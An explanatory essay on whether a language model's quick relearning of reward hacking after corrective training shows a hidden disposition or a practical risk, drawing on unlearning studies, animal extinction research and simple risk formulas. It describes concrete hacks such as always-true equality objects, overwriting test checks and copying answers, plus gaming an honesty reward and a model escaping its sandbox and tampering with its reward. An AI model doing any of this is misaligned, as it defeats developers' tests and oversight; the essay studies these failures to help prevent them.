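# Does it matter that a corrected AI model quickly relearns reward hacking, if we cannot tell what is going on inside it?

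## Reward hacking, its correction and the speed of relearning

Reward hacking is behavior in which an AI system earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, without doing what the task's designers intended. It occurs in language models because developers train them partly by scoring their outputs and reinforcing whatever scores well. A developer who catches a model reward hacking can often train it to stop, but sometimes the corrected model relearns the behavior after very little further training. People who work on such corrections interpret this fast relearning either as a clue that the behavior was never really removed, or as a practical risk regardless of what is going on inside the model, since most models go through more training later.

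Coding gives the clearest examples. Suppose a model must write a function that sorts a list. The test runs the function on the numbers 3, 1, 2 and checks that the result equals 1, 2, 3. Python lets a programmer define what "equals" means for a new kind of object, so the model can write a function that sorts nothing and returns an object whose equality check always comes out true. The test then passes whatever the expected answer is. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained language models on competition programming problems and saw this trick, which they call AlwaysEqual, emerge. Early in training the model sorted the list honestly. By step 140 it wrote in its reasoning that AlwaysEqual was "not solving the problem" and added, "The tests will still accept it, so I'll submit."

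Beigi and colleagues trained a model on a proxy reward, the share of tests a program passed from an incomplete set with three known loopholes. To measure whether the model did the intended task, they used a gold reward, the share of tests passed from a complete set. They counted an output as a reward hack when its proxy reward was at least 0.8 and its gold reward was below 0.1. During training, the proxy pass rate rose to 0.86, while the gold pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. The hack rate, the share of the model's outputs on a fixed set of tasks that were reward hacks, levelled off near 0.65.

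### How training strengthens a hack, and how developers correct it

Training changes a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its outputs, in many small steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each step makes a set of example answers more probable, so that the model comes to imitate them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scorer rates them, and each step makes the better-rated answers more probable. GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is a common variant of RL that samples several answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another. An answer with reward r gets the advantage

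A = (r − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A positive advantage makes an answer more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave 0.5 points for code that compiles and 3 more for code that passes every test. If four answers compile and only one passes, the rewards are 3.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so the passing answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. The advantage is the same however the answer passed. Wu and Tang deliberately let their models edit the test function, and the models learned to overwrite its checks with print statements that could not fail.

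The same arithmetic implies that RL cannot strengthen a hack the model never produces. If all four answers fail honestly and earn 0.5, none scores higher than the others, so the model learns nothing from that step. RL "can only reinforce what's already there", as Sondej, Yang and Windys (2025) put it in *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*. This is one reason to care about the residual rate, which is the hack rate after a correction and before any further training.

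Corrective training is further training meant to stop an observed behavior. In its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate honest answers. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a model organism, which is a model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the misbehavior. Theirs cheated on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint toward a wrong option. The hint switched its answer to the planted one on 70.3% of the questions it got right without the hint. SFT on 1,000 hinted questions, each with honest reasoning and the true answer, cut that figure to 5.9% in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download.

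The RL counterpart is to reward honest answers. With +1 for the true answer and −1 for the planted one, GRPO lowered the same model's rate to 6.6%. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, GRPO alone failed, leaving the rate at 74.8%, but one pass of SFT before GRPO lowered it to 1.3%. This fits the arithmetic above, because GRPO can reward honest answers only if the group contains at least a few.

A developer can also fix the scorer and continue training. That may mean closing the loophole in the tests, or subtracting reward whenever a second model flags an answer as a hack, which Wu and Tang tried with Claude 4.5 Haiku as the judge. But a repair covers only the flaws someone has found. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers took a reward model, a separate model that learns to score answers, and retrained it on data aimed at the exploits they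 had seen. The model in training hacked the new scorer too, mostly through different exploits.

Removing bad examples from the training data can achieve even less. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), a model fine-tuned on 605 demonstrations of reward hacking scored 63.5 out of 100 on a hacking scale, compared with 20.9 for the original model. Deleting 151 of the demonstrations did not change the score.

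### Measuring relearning speed

A low hack rate after correction describes the model as it is today. Relearning speed describes how it responds to later training, meaning any training that the developer or someone else applies after the correction. Written out,

T(model, procedure, h) = the first step t at which H(t) ≥ h

where H(t) is the hack rate after t steps of training that model by that procedure, and h is a threshold the experimenter picks. A small T means fast relearning. If the hack rate stays under h for a whole run of 1,000 steps, all anyone knows is that T exceeds 1,000.

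The closest published version of this measurement is in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026). Luo, Lee and colleagues trained small models on an artificial grammar, fine-tuned them on text with half of the grammar's rules deleted, and then returned to the full grammar. They define relearning time as the number of steps until the share of deleted rules in the model's output first reaches 0.45, where 0.5 is the normal share. Beigi and colleagues set the threshold for hacking at a rate of 0.25 on two consecutive checks. Neither threshold is more correct, but the relearning time T can't be interpreted unless the experimenter states the threshold.

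Two models can match on the hack rate and differ enormously on T. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Corrected model | Hack rate today | T under RL with a hackable reward (h = 25%) | T under fine-tuning on unrelated data (h = 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 20 steps | more than 1,000 steps |
| B | 2% | 160 steps | 400 steps |

A check of current behavior would rate A and B the same. A relapses eight times as fast as B under RL with a hackable reward, but B relapses faster under fine-tuning on unrelated data. T is therefore a property of a model and a training procedure together, and calling either model the fast relearner makes sense only if the training is specified.

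Real retraining procedures can produce results this different. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers edited a model so that it stopped reproducing a memorized secret, and they counted the secret as recovered once the model gave it a probability above 0.90. Training on the secret itself brought it back in a single step. This is an instance of targeted fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the corrected behavior. The researchers also tried benign fine-tuning, which is further training on data unrelated to that behavior. Fifty steps on ordinary text from the same domain never raised the probability above 0.0026.

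The procedure includes its settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. When Luo and colleagues varied the learning rate, the number of steps needed to suppress the deleted rules changed in inverse proportion, so a T of 20 at one learning rate is not comparable with a T of 20 at another.

It also matters that some models take to reward hacking more readily than others before any correction. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports fine-tuning two model families on 13 kinds of coding exploit and testing them on 13 new kinds. Without being told to look for exploits, a GPT-OSS model used them in about a quarter of cases and a Qwen 3 model in under 5%.

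This works only if the evaluator that counts hacks is separate from the one used in training. A hackable proxy gives a hack the same score as an honest solution, so the training score can rise whether the hack rate rises, falls or stays the same. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) runs each program against a ground-truth evaluator and also checks whether the program tried to overwrite the tests. Some programs are correct but also tampered with the tests. Under the definition used here, those are not hacks because they do the task, but an experimenter who counts them as hacks will get a smaller T.

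To measure how often a model hacks, the experimenter also has to leave the loophole open. Wu and Tang kept the test function editable when they measured the hack rate and locked it when they measured honest skill. Even a good second evaluator can overcount hacks. EleutherAI compared a weak checker with a secure one and found that many of the apparent hacks were honest but buggy programs that the weak checker had let through.

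### Suppression and removal

Corrective training can make a model reward hack less often in two ways that look identical from outside. It may remove whatever inside the model produced the hacking, or it may leave that in place and keep it from affecting the model's behavior. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes the second outcome in research on unlearning, the attempt to make a model forget something specific. In the cases it describes, some neurons learn to stop the model from showing the target knowledge, but the knowledge remains in the model.

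*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives an exact definition of removing a fact. The weights after unlearning, U(θ), must share no information with the answer, Y, which is written I(U(θ), Y) = 0. For example, suppose a model has learned whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the resulting weights should be no different, apart from random variation, from those of a model that had learned the other year and then undergone the same unlearning.

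A hacking habit is hard to remove this way. A model needs to know how equality works in Python to write honest code, so nobody would want to remove it. A correction should remove the vaguer tendency to use that knowledge to cheat the tests. Sondej and colleagues expect such tendencies to be harder than facts to separate from general ability.

Fine-tuning can suppress a behavior without removing its internal basis, at least in small models trained on artificial data. In the grammar experiment, use of the deleted rules fell from one half to nearly zero early in fine-tuning, but the models' internal states continued to represent those rules as equivalent to the surviving ones for orders of magnitude more steps. Luo and colleagues could see this because they had written the grammar and knew what structure to look for.

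Nobody has that advantage with a commercial model that has learned to reward hack. One substitute is a probe, a simple classifier that checks a model's internal activity for signs of some property. Probes can miss information the model still has. Deeb and Roger point out that probes find nearly nothing in models treated with one unlearning method, although adversarial prompts still extract the information. Probes can also become outdated. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), researchers penalized a model directly whenever internal monitors detected hacking. By step 720, all of those monitors had stopped flagging known hacks at their original thresholds, even in runs where hacking stayed low.

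The model's written reasoning is no more reliable as a guide. Beigi and colleagues asked models directly how a given solution might exploit the tests. About a third of the understanding the models showed in their answers was missing from the reasoning they had written while solving the task.

Testing outputs more thoroughly does not help either, because different weights can produce the same behavior. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*. Take a network that multiplies its input by W₁ and then by W₂. Replace W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹, where A is any invertible matrix. The two A's cancel, so every output stays the same, but a training step can now change the outputs differently. For example, the weights 1 and 1 multiply an input by 1, and so do the weights 10 and 0.1. For a small training step, the change in the output is proportional to the sum of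 the squared weights, which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. The second model's output therefore moves about fifty times as far in response to the same example, although no test of the two models' outputs before that step could have told them apart. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference in trained networks. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, two models with closely matched outputs relearned at very different speeds.

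### Two readings of relearning speed

On the indirect reading, T is evidence about what the correction left behind. Learning a behavior from scratch is slow because training has to build the internal structure that supports it. A model that regains the behavior in a handful of steps probably had most of that structure already, which would mean that the correction suppressed the behavior without removing the structure. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, an essay by one of the researchers behind the matched-outputs experiment, states, "The structure that supports the capability has never left." One could draw the same inference from Beigi and colleagues' observation that a model trained out of hacking returned to it far sooner than it had first learned it. People who reason this way also worry that a surviving disposition might show itself in some untested situation,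 without any retraining. They use T as a substitute for an inspection that nobody can yet perform, and would not need it if a reliable inspection existed.

On the direct reading, T matters because it helps predict whether the hacking will come back, regardless of the model's internals. Developers and customers keep modifying models after a correction, so He and colleagues judge corrections partly by whether they survive further training. The importance of T depends on how it compares with the training that is likely to happen. A T of 20 steps is alarming if customers routinely run 500 steps of that kind of training, but matters little if nobody ever will. It also matters how T compares with the detection interval, the amount of later training between checks for the behavior, because hacking that returns within that interval can do damage before anyone looks. Even with perfect knowledge of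 the internals, this concern would remain unless the weights were permanently frozen.

Sondej held both views in the discussion under his progress report. He conceded that "If such behavioral suppression was robust, that would indeed be enough", referring to ordinary behavioral training, but doubted that it would stay robust once people started modifying the model. Later in the thread, he called the erosion of good behavior under unrelated training "a symptom of the bad stuff only being disabled, not removed".

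The direct and indirect readings lead to different conclusions about methods that slow relearning without removing the capability. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) presents an unlearning method after which a hazardous capability returned more slowly than after rival methods, and describes the result as "delayed rather than prevented recovery". On the direct reading, that delay is worth having if it outlasts the model's further training. On the indirect reading, it makes relearning speed unreliable as evidence, because a large T may reflect only an obstacle to learning, with the capability still intact.

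## Relearning speed as evidence of what remains inside the model

The idea that fast relearning reveals a surviving memory is much older than language models. In 1885 the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published experiments in which he memorized lists of nonsense syllables, let some time pass, and then memorized the same lists again. He expressed the time he saved on the second occasion as a share of the time he had needed on the first:

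savings = (first learning time − relearning time) / first learning time

A list that took 20 minutes to learn at first and 12 minutes to relearn a month later would give savings of 40%. Ebbinghaus took savings as a sign that part of a list was still in his memory, even when he could not consciously recall it.

### Rapid reacquisition in animals

Psychologists later found the same effect in conditioning experiments, in which an animal learns to respond to a signal, such as a tone, because something such as food or a puff of air follows it. If the signal then keeps appearing alone, the response fades, which is called extinction. In *Trace Eyeblink Conditioning in Mice*, nine mice that had learned to blink at a signal had response rates below 5% within three extinction sessions. When training resumed, every mouse passed the experimenters' learning criterion of 50% within one to three sessions,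 sooner than it had the first time. That criterion plays the same role as the threshold h in the definition of T.

*A Rescorla-Wagner drift-diffusion model of conditioning and timing* describes faster reacquisition as "a consistent finding". It is hard to square with the classic theory of conditioning, the Rescorla-Wagner model, in which an animal stores one number, V, for the strength of an association. In a simplified form, each trial changes V by

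ΔV = α(λ − V)

where α is a learning rate and λ is 1 if the important event follows the signal and 0 if it does not. With α = 0.1, V starts at 0 and passes 0.5 on the seventh rewarded trial. A long extinction brings V back to about 0, so the theory predicts that the animal will need another seven trials. Real animals need fewer, which means that extinction did not return them to where they started.

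This is the best argument for the indirect reading, and it also applies to language models. A model that had truly lost the habit of hacking should take as long to learn it as a model that never had it.

In animals, though, relearning speed is only part of the evidence. *The computational nature of memory modification* lists several ways an extinguished response can return without retraining. It can return after a delay, after the animal receives the food or shock without the cue that used to predict it, or when the animal goes back to the place where it learned the response. These recoveries are a large part of why psychologists now reject the idea that extinction is unlearning.

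Another possible explanation for the speed is that the first rewarded trial after extinction reminds the animal that the old conditions are back. Rewarded trials follow one another during the original training, and unrewarded trials follow one another during ordinary extinction, so a reward may signal that more are coming. The psychologist Mark Bouton and his colleagues tested this in rodents by mixing occasional rewarded trials into extinction, at first two in every eight. According to *The effect of gradual extinction training*, these animals relearned more slowly than animals given ordinary extinction. Bouton's explanation is that they had learned that an unrewarded trial could follow a rewarded one, so a single reward no longer signaled more to come.

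In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, Bouton describes extinction as inhibition tied to a particular context, with the original learning still in place. Both groups had the same original training and so presumably retained the same learning, yet they relearned at different speeds. Fast relearning therefore did not show how much was stored, because it also depended on how well the new trials brought the old behavior back.

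A language model cannot remember earlier training examples the way a rat remembers earlier trials, since only its weights carry over from one step to the next. But a small T is still similarly ambiguous, because it could mean that much of the old structure survived or that the retraining data was unusually good at reactivating a small part of it.

### Two students with the same outputs

Researchers can run a cleaner experiment on language models than on animals, because they can build a comparison model that never learned the material. Lee and colleagues did this in their work on distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's output probabilities.

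The researchers first trained a reference model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens (word fragments) of English and a billion of Korean. They trained another model of the same design, called the oracle, on the English alone. The oracle is what a perfect method for unlearning Korean would produce. They then used it as the teacher for two students. One started as a copy of the reference model, which knew Korean, and the other started from random weights.

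Each student learned by reducing the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the teacher's probabilities, P, and its own, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

The sum runs over the possible next tokens x and is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the student gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37. The divergence fell almost to zero for both students, and the matching covered Korean text as well as English, so the two students' outputs were practically the same.

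Lee and colleagues then trained both students and the oracle on Korean for 500 steps. The student that started from the reference model learned Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle. This held at every learning rate they tried, which is reassuring because T depends so much on the learning rate. They got the same result with arithmetic, where addition and subtraction were the skills to keep and multiplication and division the ones to forget.

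The design rules out a common objection to relearning tests, that a model may relearn quickly because it was showing a little of the behavior all along. The two students' outputs matched before retraining began, so the difference in speed must have come from their weights, which differed because only one student had previously been trained on Korean.

A follow-up experiment varied how much of that history was left. The researchers took a model that had undergone ordinary unlearning and blended its weights, θ, with random noise, N:

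θ(damaged) = (1 − α)θ + αβN

Here β sets the scale of the noise and α sets how much of the old model it replaces. They then repaired the damaged model by distillation until it regained at least 95% of its teacher's performance on the material it was supposed to keep, or had gone through the training data once. The larger α was, the more slowly the repaired model relearned. For Korean, the benefit was visible at α = 0.2 and grew roughly in proportion to α, while for multiplication and division, α had to reach about 0.55 to make a meaningful difference. This pattern is hard to explain unless the old weights made relearning fast.

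*Probe-Geometry Alignment* reports a compatible result without any relearning. Researchers distilled a tiny model that had memorized nine strings toward a teacher that had memorized none. The student's probability of reciting a string fell from 0.978 to 0.000026, and its general predictions were almost exactly as good as the teacher's. The researchers then fitted a probe to tell memorized prefixes from others, and tested it on new prefixes. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the probe was right at most 66% of the time in the teacher but up to 92% in the student. So the student behaved like a model that had never memorized anything, but its internal activity still resembled the original model's.

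Both experiments used small models and gave them something fairly clear-cut to forget. Korean was either in the training data or it wasn't, and the researchers controlled all of that data. Neither condition holds for reward hacking in a commercial model, which weakens the inference considerably.

### Reversible forgetting in larger models

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) used larger models that other developers had already trained, mainly Yi-6B and Qwen-2.5-7B, which have about six and seven billion weights. They made the models unlearn sets of scientific abstracts and computer code, then briefly trained them to see what came back.

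They sort the outcomes by two properties. Forgetting is reversible if relearning restores accuracy on the forgotten text to nearly its original level. It is catastrophic if accuracy also collapses on text the model was supposed to keep. The ideal is forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic, because it would remove only the target.

To look inside the models, Xu and colleagues ran the same texts through each version and recorded the activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. Their summary measure uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of numbers varies most. They placed each layer's average activations on a plane defined by the original model's top two directions and measured how far that point had moved:

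mean PCA distance = (1/L) Σ ‖pᵢ(new) − pᵢ(original)‖

where L is the number of layers and pᵢ is the point for layer i. They checked this against three other measures. The cosine between the main directions before and after shows whether a layer's activity still varies along the same line. Centered kernel alignment compares which texts produce similar activations in the two versions, and equals 1 when that pattern has not changed. Fisher information estimates how strongly each weight affects the model's predictions.

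After a single unlearning request, all four measures barely changed, and brief retraining on the forgotten text often restored the lost accuracy. In the more revealing runs, Yi-6B processed 100 requests in a row by gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training so that each step makes the unwanted text less probable. The learning rate used for unlearning determined the outcome. The original model scored 78.9% on the text to be forgotten and 65.5% on the text to be kept.

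| Learning rate of unlearning | Forgotten text, after unlearning | Forgotten text, after relearning | Kept text, after relearning | Mean PCA distance before relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 65.2% | 9.6 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 11.5 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 133.2 |

Accuracy after unlearning poorly predicts how well a model will relearn. Two models scored 9.1% and 0.0%, which both look like total failure, but one recovered completely and the other hardly at all. They already differed in internal distance before any relearning. This supports the indirect reading, since the models that relearned well were those whose internals had changed least.

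Relearning also detected retained material that other tests missed. In a run at a slightly different learning rate, accuracy on the forgotten text was 0.00% after unlearning. Xu and colleagues tried rephrasing the inputs, adding a jailbreak prompt, showing the model five examples from the forgotten set, and storing its weights at lower precision. None of these raised accuracy above 0.03%, but retraining on the forgotten text raised it to 78.2%.

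One weakness of the experiment is that it has no equivalent of the oracle, a model that never saw the texts. A model can predict much of a scientific abstract without having read it. When a model that has lost nearly all its abilities climbs back to 80%, some of the gain may come from recovering general skill with language and code, and only some from remembering the specific texts. Without an oracle for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the gain comes from each.

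### How the retraining data affects the inference

In the same gradient-ascent run, how much accuracy the model recovered depended on the retraining data. Xu and colleagues varied the amount of data, measured as a percentage of the size of the forgotten set. At 10%, retraining on the forgotten text restored accuracy to 67.3%, while unrelated text left it at 0.02%. At 100%, unrelated text raised it to 65.7%.

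Recovery after training on unrelated text is in principle stronger evidence that a secret remained in the model than recovery after training on the secret itself. Training on the secret will teach it to any model that can learn, even one that never knew it. Unrelated text contains nothing about the secret, so if the secret comes back, it must have been in the model already. Xu and colleagues' version of the test is less conclusive because general ability may account for much of the recovery.

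The memorized-secret experiments in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* avoid that problem, because nobody can guess an arbitrary string of digits from general skill. The one-step recovery described earlier followed an edit to the value matrices, which determine what information a network's attention mechanism passes along. In the same model, which had only 810,496 weights, recovery took three steps after edits to the feedforward layers and two after an edit to the embeddings, the numbers that represent each input character.

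The unedited model also took two steps, although it had never lost the secret, so the number of steps cannot measure how much had to be restored. It was also slower than an edited model, which shows that a difference of a step or so at this scale is not evidence of what remains. The comparison lacks a model that never knew the secret. A network this small, with an alphabet of 43 characters, might learn a short string from scratch in a few steps.

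Training on unrelated text gave the opposite impression, because it never brought the secret back in the edited model. A randomly initialized model that had never been trained on the secret also stayed below a probability of 0.016, while the unedited model gave the secret a probability of 0.99998 from the first step. By this test, the edit seemed to have removed the secret. Yet a probe could still pick out the memorized material in the edited model perfectly, so the researchers concluded that the edit had suppressed the secret without removing it.

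Setting the embeddings of the secret's characters to zero was the only intervention that reduced the probe's accuracy to chance. If the relearning test used that edit, a model in which the probe found no trace of the secret relearned it as fast as a model that had kept it. In that case, either the probe missed a remaining trace, or the model relearned quickly without one.

### The inference as a likelihood ratio

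These results are easier to compare in terms of probability. Let S be the hypothesis that the disposition survived the correction and F the observation that the model relearned fast. Bayes' rule gives

P(S | F) / P(not S | F) = [P(S) / P(not S)] × [P(F | S) / P(F | not S)]

The last factor, the likelihood ratio, determines how far the observation should change anyone's mind. Suppose that survival and removal seem equally likely beforehand, and that a surviving disposition leads to fast relearning 90% of the time. If fast relearning happens 10% of the time without a surviving disposition, the ratio is 9 and the probability of survival rises from 50% to 90%. If it happens 60% of the time without one, the ratio is 1.5 and the probability of survival rises only to 60%. Someone who began at 20% would end at 69% in the first case and 27% in the second. These numbers are illustrative, but they show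 how much the conclusion depends on P(F | not S), the probability of fast relearning without a surviving disposition. We cannot learn that probability from a relearning test on the corrected model alone.

When Lee and colleagues measured relearning of Korean, the student with a history relearned it fast, while the student without one and the oracle did not. The likelihood ratio in that setting is therefore high, but two things could make it much lower for reward hacking.

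The first is that models already know most hacks from pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text. For example, Python's standard testing library includes an object called ANY that compares equal to everything. Programmers use it legitimately, so a model that has read a lot of Python has probably seen the idea behind the AlwaysEqual trick many times. Replacing a real function with a stand-in is also routine in testing. A model that has never hacked may need only a little training to start. In that case, fast relearning shows only that the knowledge is still there, not that a tendency to cheat with it survived.

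Lee and colleagues could keep Korean out of the oracle's training data, but a true oracle for reward hacking would need pretraining data with no trace of these techniques, which would make it a worse programmer. A weaker comparison is feasible. A developer could copy the model before it learns to hack, give the copy a similar amount of reinforcement learning on the same problems with sound tests, and then expose the copy and the corrected model to the same hackable reward. If the corrected model relapses in 20 steps and the copy starts hacking in 25, a surviving disposition explains very little of the relapse's speed, but it probably explains a lot if the copy needs 500 steps.

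This is also a fairer comparison than the one Ebbinghaus used. Comparing how quickly a model relapses with how quickly it first learned to hack, as one might with Beigi and colleagues' result, includes the effects of everything else the model learned in between. By the time it relapses, the model may be better at programming and more used to the format of the problems, and either could help it relearn hacking faster.

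Alternatively, the model may learn everything fast. A high learning rate makes T small for almost any behavior, and the arrangement of the weights can do the same. Bakman and colleagues prove that two models with identical outputs can respond very differently to the same training step, and the difference need not involve a particular disposition. A developer can check for this by teaching the corrected model a harmless new habit of similar difficulty, such as ending every function with an odd comment. If the model learns that habit in 15 steps, relearning the hack in 20 is unremarkable.

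Under reinforcement learning, relearning speed also depends on how often the corrected model still hacks. A model that hacks in 2% of its answers produces a hack that training can reinforce much sooner than one that hacks in 0.1%. A check on a few dozen outputs could easily miss this difference, and a developer might then attribute the faster relapse to hidden structure when it came from behavior that a larger sample would have caught.

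A developer can also look for evidence other than relearning speed, for instance by asking the model how a solution could exploit the tests, as Beigi and colleagues did. But a model can know how an exploit works without being inclined to use it, so its answers also leave open whether it has kept the tendency or only the knowledge.

### Slow relearning

With the first set of numbers above, slow relearning would be strong evidence of removal. It would occur 10% of the time if the disposition survived and 90% of the time if it was removed, so observing it would lower the probability of survival from 0.5 to 0.1. This assumes that a surviving disposition leads to fast relearning 90% of the time. If it does so only half the time, the probability of survival after slow relearning is still 0.36.

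There are good reasons to doubt that slower relearning means more was forgotten. Bouton's rodents relearned more slowly after occasional rewards during extinction, although his theory gives no reason to think they had forgotten more. General damage to a model can also slow relearning. In the harshest run by Xu and colleagues, the model failed to relearn the forgotten text, but it also scored 1.8% on text it was supposed to keep. A model in that state can hardly learn anything, so its failure to relearn one thing doesn't show whether the unlearning was selective.

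The retraining may also be too weak to reveal what remains in the model. Xu and colleagues found one case that looked like lasting, targeted forgetting, using a method that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forgotten text fell from 78.9% to 27.8% and recovered only to 31.5% after training on unrelated data, while accuracy on the kept text fell less, from 65.5% to 51.4%. They call the forgetting "seemingly irreversible" because they had restricted what the model could relearn from. In their main experiments, a tenth of the forgotten text was often enough to restore performance. Lee and colleagues tested two unlearning methods that other researchers had designed to resist relearning, and found that both lost much of their effect under stronger retraining. For this reason, they tried many learning rates and judged each model by its fastest recovery.

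Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because it cannot strengthen a hack that the model never tries. A correction that stops the model from hacking on the training problems may produce a very large T there while leaving the disposition intact for other situations. Animal research has found a close parallel, called renewal. *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse* describes experiments in which an animal learns to take a drug in one setting, stops in a second setting where responding no longer brings the drug, and is then tested back in the first, where the old behavior can return. A model corrected on short programming problems might similarly keep hacking in long projects with many files, and retraining it on the short problems, however long, might never reveal this.

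## Relearning speed as a risk in its own right

A developer deciding whether to release a corrected model may never find out what the correction left inside it. The direct reading gives a reason to care about relearning speed anyway. It rests on three premises:

1. Models often go through more training after a correction.
2. Some of that later training rewards reward hacking or contains demonstrations of it.
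3. The sooner a model reacquires the habit, the more likely it is to have it before anyone notices.

If all three premises hold, a corrected model with a small T is riskier than one with a large T, other things being equal. None of the premises is about the model's internals, so the argument would still work even if the correction had erased every trace of the old disposition.

The discussion under Sondej's progress report contains both this position and some of the main doubts about it. A commenter asked what removal would add. If the aim is a model that never tries bad behavior during RL, the commenter argued, ordinary behavioral training can target that directly, because it is a property of the model's behavior. Sondej, who had agreed that robust suppression would be enough, replied by ranking behavioral suppression lowest, removal from the weights or resistance to low-effort attacks in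 the middle, and resistance to any fine-tuning attack highest. His goal was the middle level, of which the direct reading needs only the resistance to low-effort attacks. The commenter also wanted "anti-erosion training", meaning ways to instill a behavior so that unrelated training does not wear it away. That goal, too, can be stated without mentioning internals.

The first premise is the easiest to accept. He et al. point out that people often fine-tune models with public weights after release, to give them new skills or specialize them in a field.

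The best evidence for the second premise comes from developers' accounts of their own training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company froze all changes to its RL environments (tasks together with the software that runs and scores them) for about a month in April 2026. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments it was using in production. The problems included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, so the hackable share was presumably smaller.

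Even a small share of hacks can have a large effect on training, because the model learns most from the attempts that earn reward. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that copied the answers to coding tasks from places such as a project's version history. In one early run, this happened in 12.33% of all attempts at one set of tasks, but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a positive reward.

The third premise depends on how quickly developers notice. Anthropic did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to reward hack until late in training. In February 2026, with better tools, it rolled back three days of RL on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. That model had started addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to game a reward for honesty. So even a developer that looks for reward hacking can lose days of training to it.

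### The risk from one round of later training

The argument becomes more precise as a formula for a single round of later training:

risk = P(the round favors the hack) × P(T < D) × harm

D is the detection interval, in steps. If nobody checks until the round is over, D is the length of the round.

Beigi and colleagues found that a corrected model reached a hack rate of 25% after 22 steps of RL, while the original model, before it had ever hacked, took 164 steps of the same RL. If a round of this training began just after a check, two such models would reach that rate 22 and 164 steps after the check.

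| Steps between checks | Model with T = 22 | Model with T = 164 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | a check at step 20, just before the threshold | a check at step 160, just before the threshold |
| 100 | passes the threshold 78 steps before the first check | still below the threshold at the first check |
| 200 | passes the threshold 178 steps before the first check | passes the threshold 36 steps before the first check |

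If the developer checks every 20 steps and sets the alarm below the 25% threshold, say at 10%, it can catch both models before they reach the threshold. The corrected model's hack rate rises from 3% to 25% in 22 steps, so it is probably well above 10% by step 20. A sample of 200 outputs would contain about 6 hacks at a 3% rate and about 40 at a 20% rate, so sampling error will rarely make one rate look like the other.

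The difference in the two models' relearning speed can matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the monitoring. With a check every 100 steps, P(T < D) is 1 for the fast model and 0 for the slow one. If one round in ten favors the hack and an unnoticed relapse does 100 units of harm, the fast model's risk is 10 units and the slow model's is 0. With a check every 200 steps, both relapses go unnoticed, so both models have a risk of 10 units even though one relearns more than seven times as fast.

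The formula treats harm as fixed, although a model that hacks unnoticed for 178 steps may do more damage than one that does so for 36. It also covers only the time until the first check. If a round with checks every 100 steps continues past the first one, the slow model passes the threshold at step 164, and nobody finds out until step 200 unless the check at step 100 gave some warning. Extra time helps only if the round ends before the relapse or the developer notices that something is wrong.

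The hack rate may give little warning. In Beigi and colleagues' original run, it rose mainly over the last sixty steps. Asking the model about sample hacks gave better warning. Some versions of the model hacked less than 5% of the time but could explain well why a hack failed the task, why the tests would accept it and how it worked. Twenty steps later, those versions were hacking 37% of the time. But these questions could not have predicted when the corrected model would relapse, because even while it behaved honestly, it answered them about as well as it had before the correction.

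T also varies from run to run, which is why the formula contains a probability. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 RL runs on coding problems with known loopholes. Hacking became dominant at different steps even when they repeated a run with the same settings. Their threshold was half of all outputs, so their figures are not comparable with a T measured at 25%. If the slow model usually takes about 164 steps but takes fewer than 100 in one run out of ten, then with a check every 100 steps its risk is 0.1 × 0.1 × 100, or 1 unit, which an average T would not show.

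A developer also cannot determine P(T < D) from the residual hack rate alone. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reported that the hack rate before training helps predict when hacking will take over, but Deng and colleagues found that hacking was much slower to take over in some models with a higher starting rate.

The harm from a relapse may go well beyond bad code. Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real RL environments that were open to hacking. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward function. Neither the same model before that training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. Later training with one or two flawed environments would presumably have a much weaker effect, but given this experiment, it is hard to assume the harm would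 be small.

### Total and excess risk

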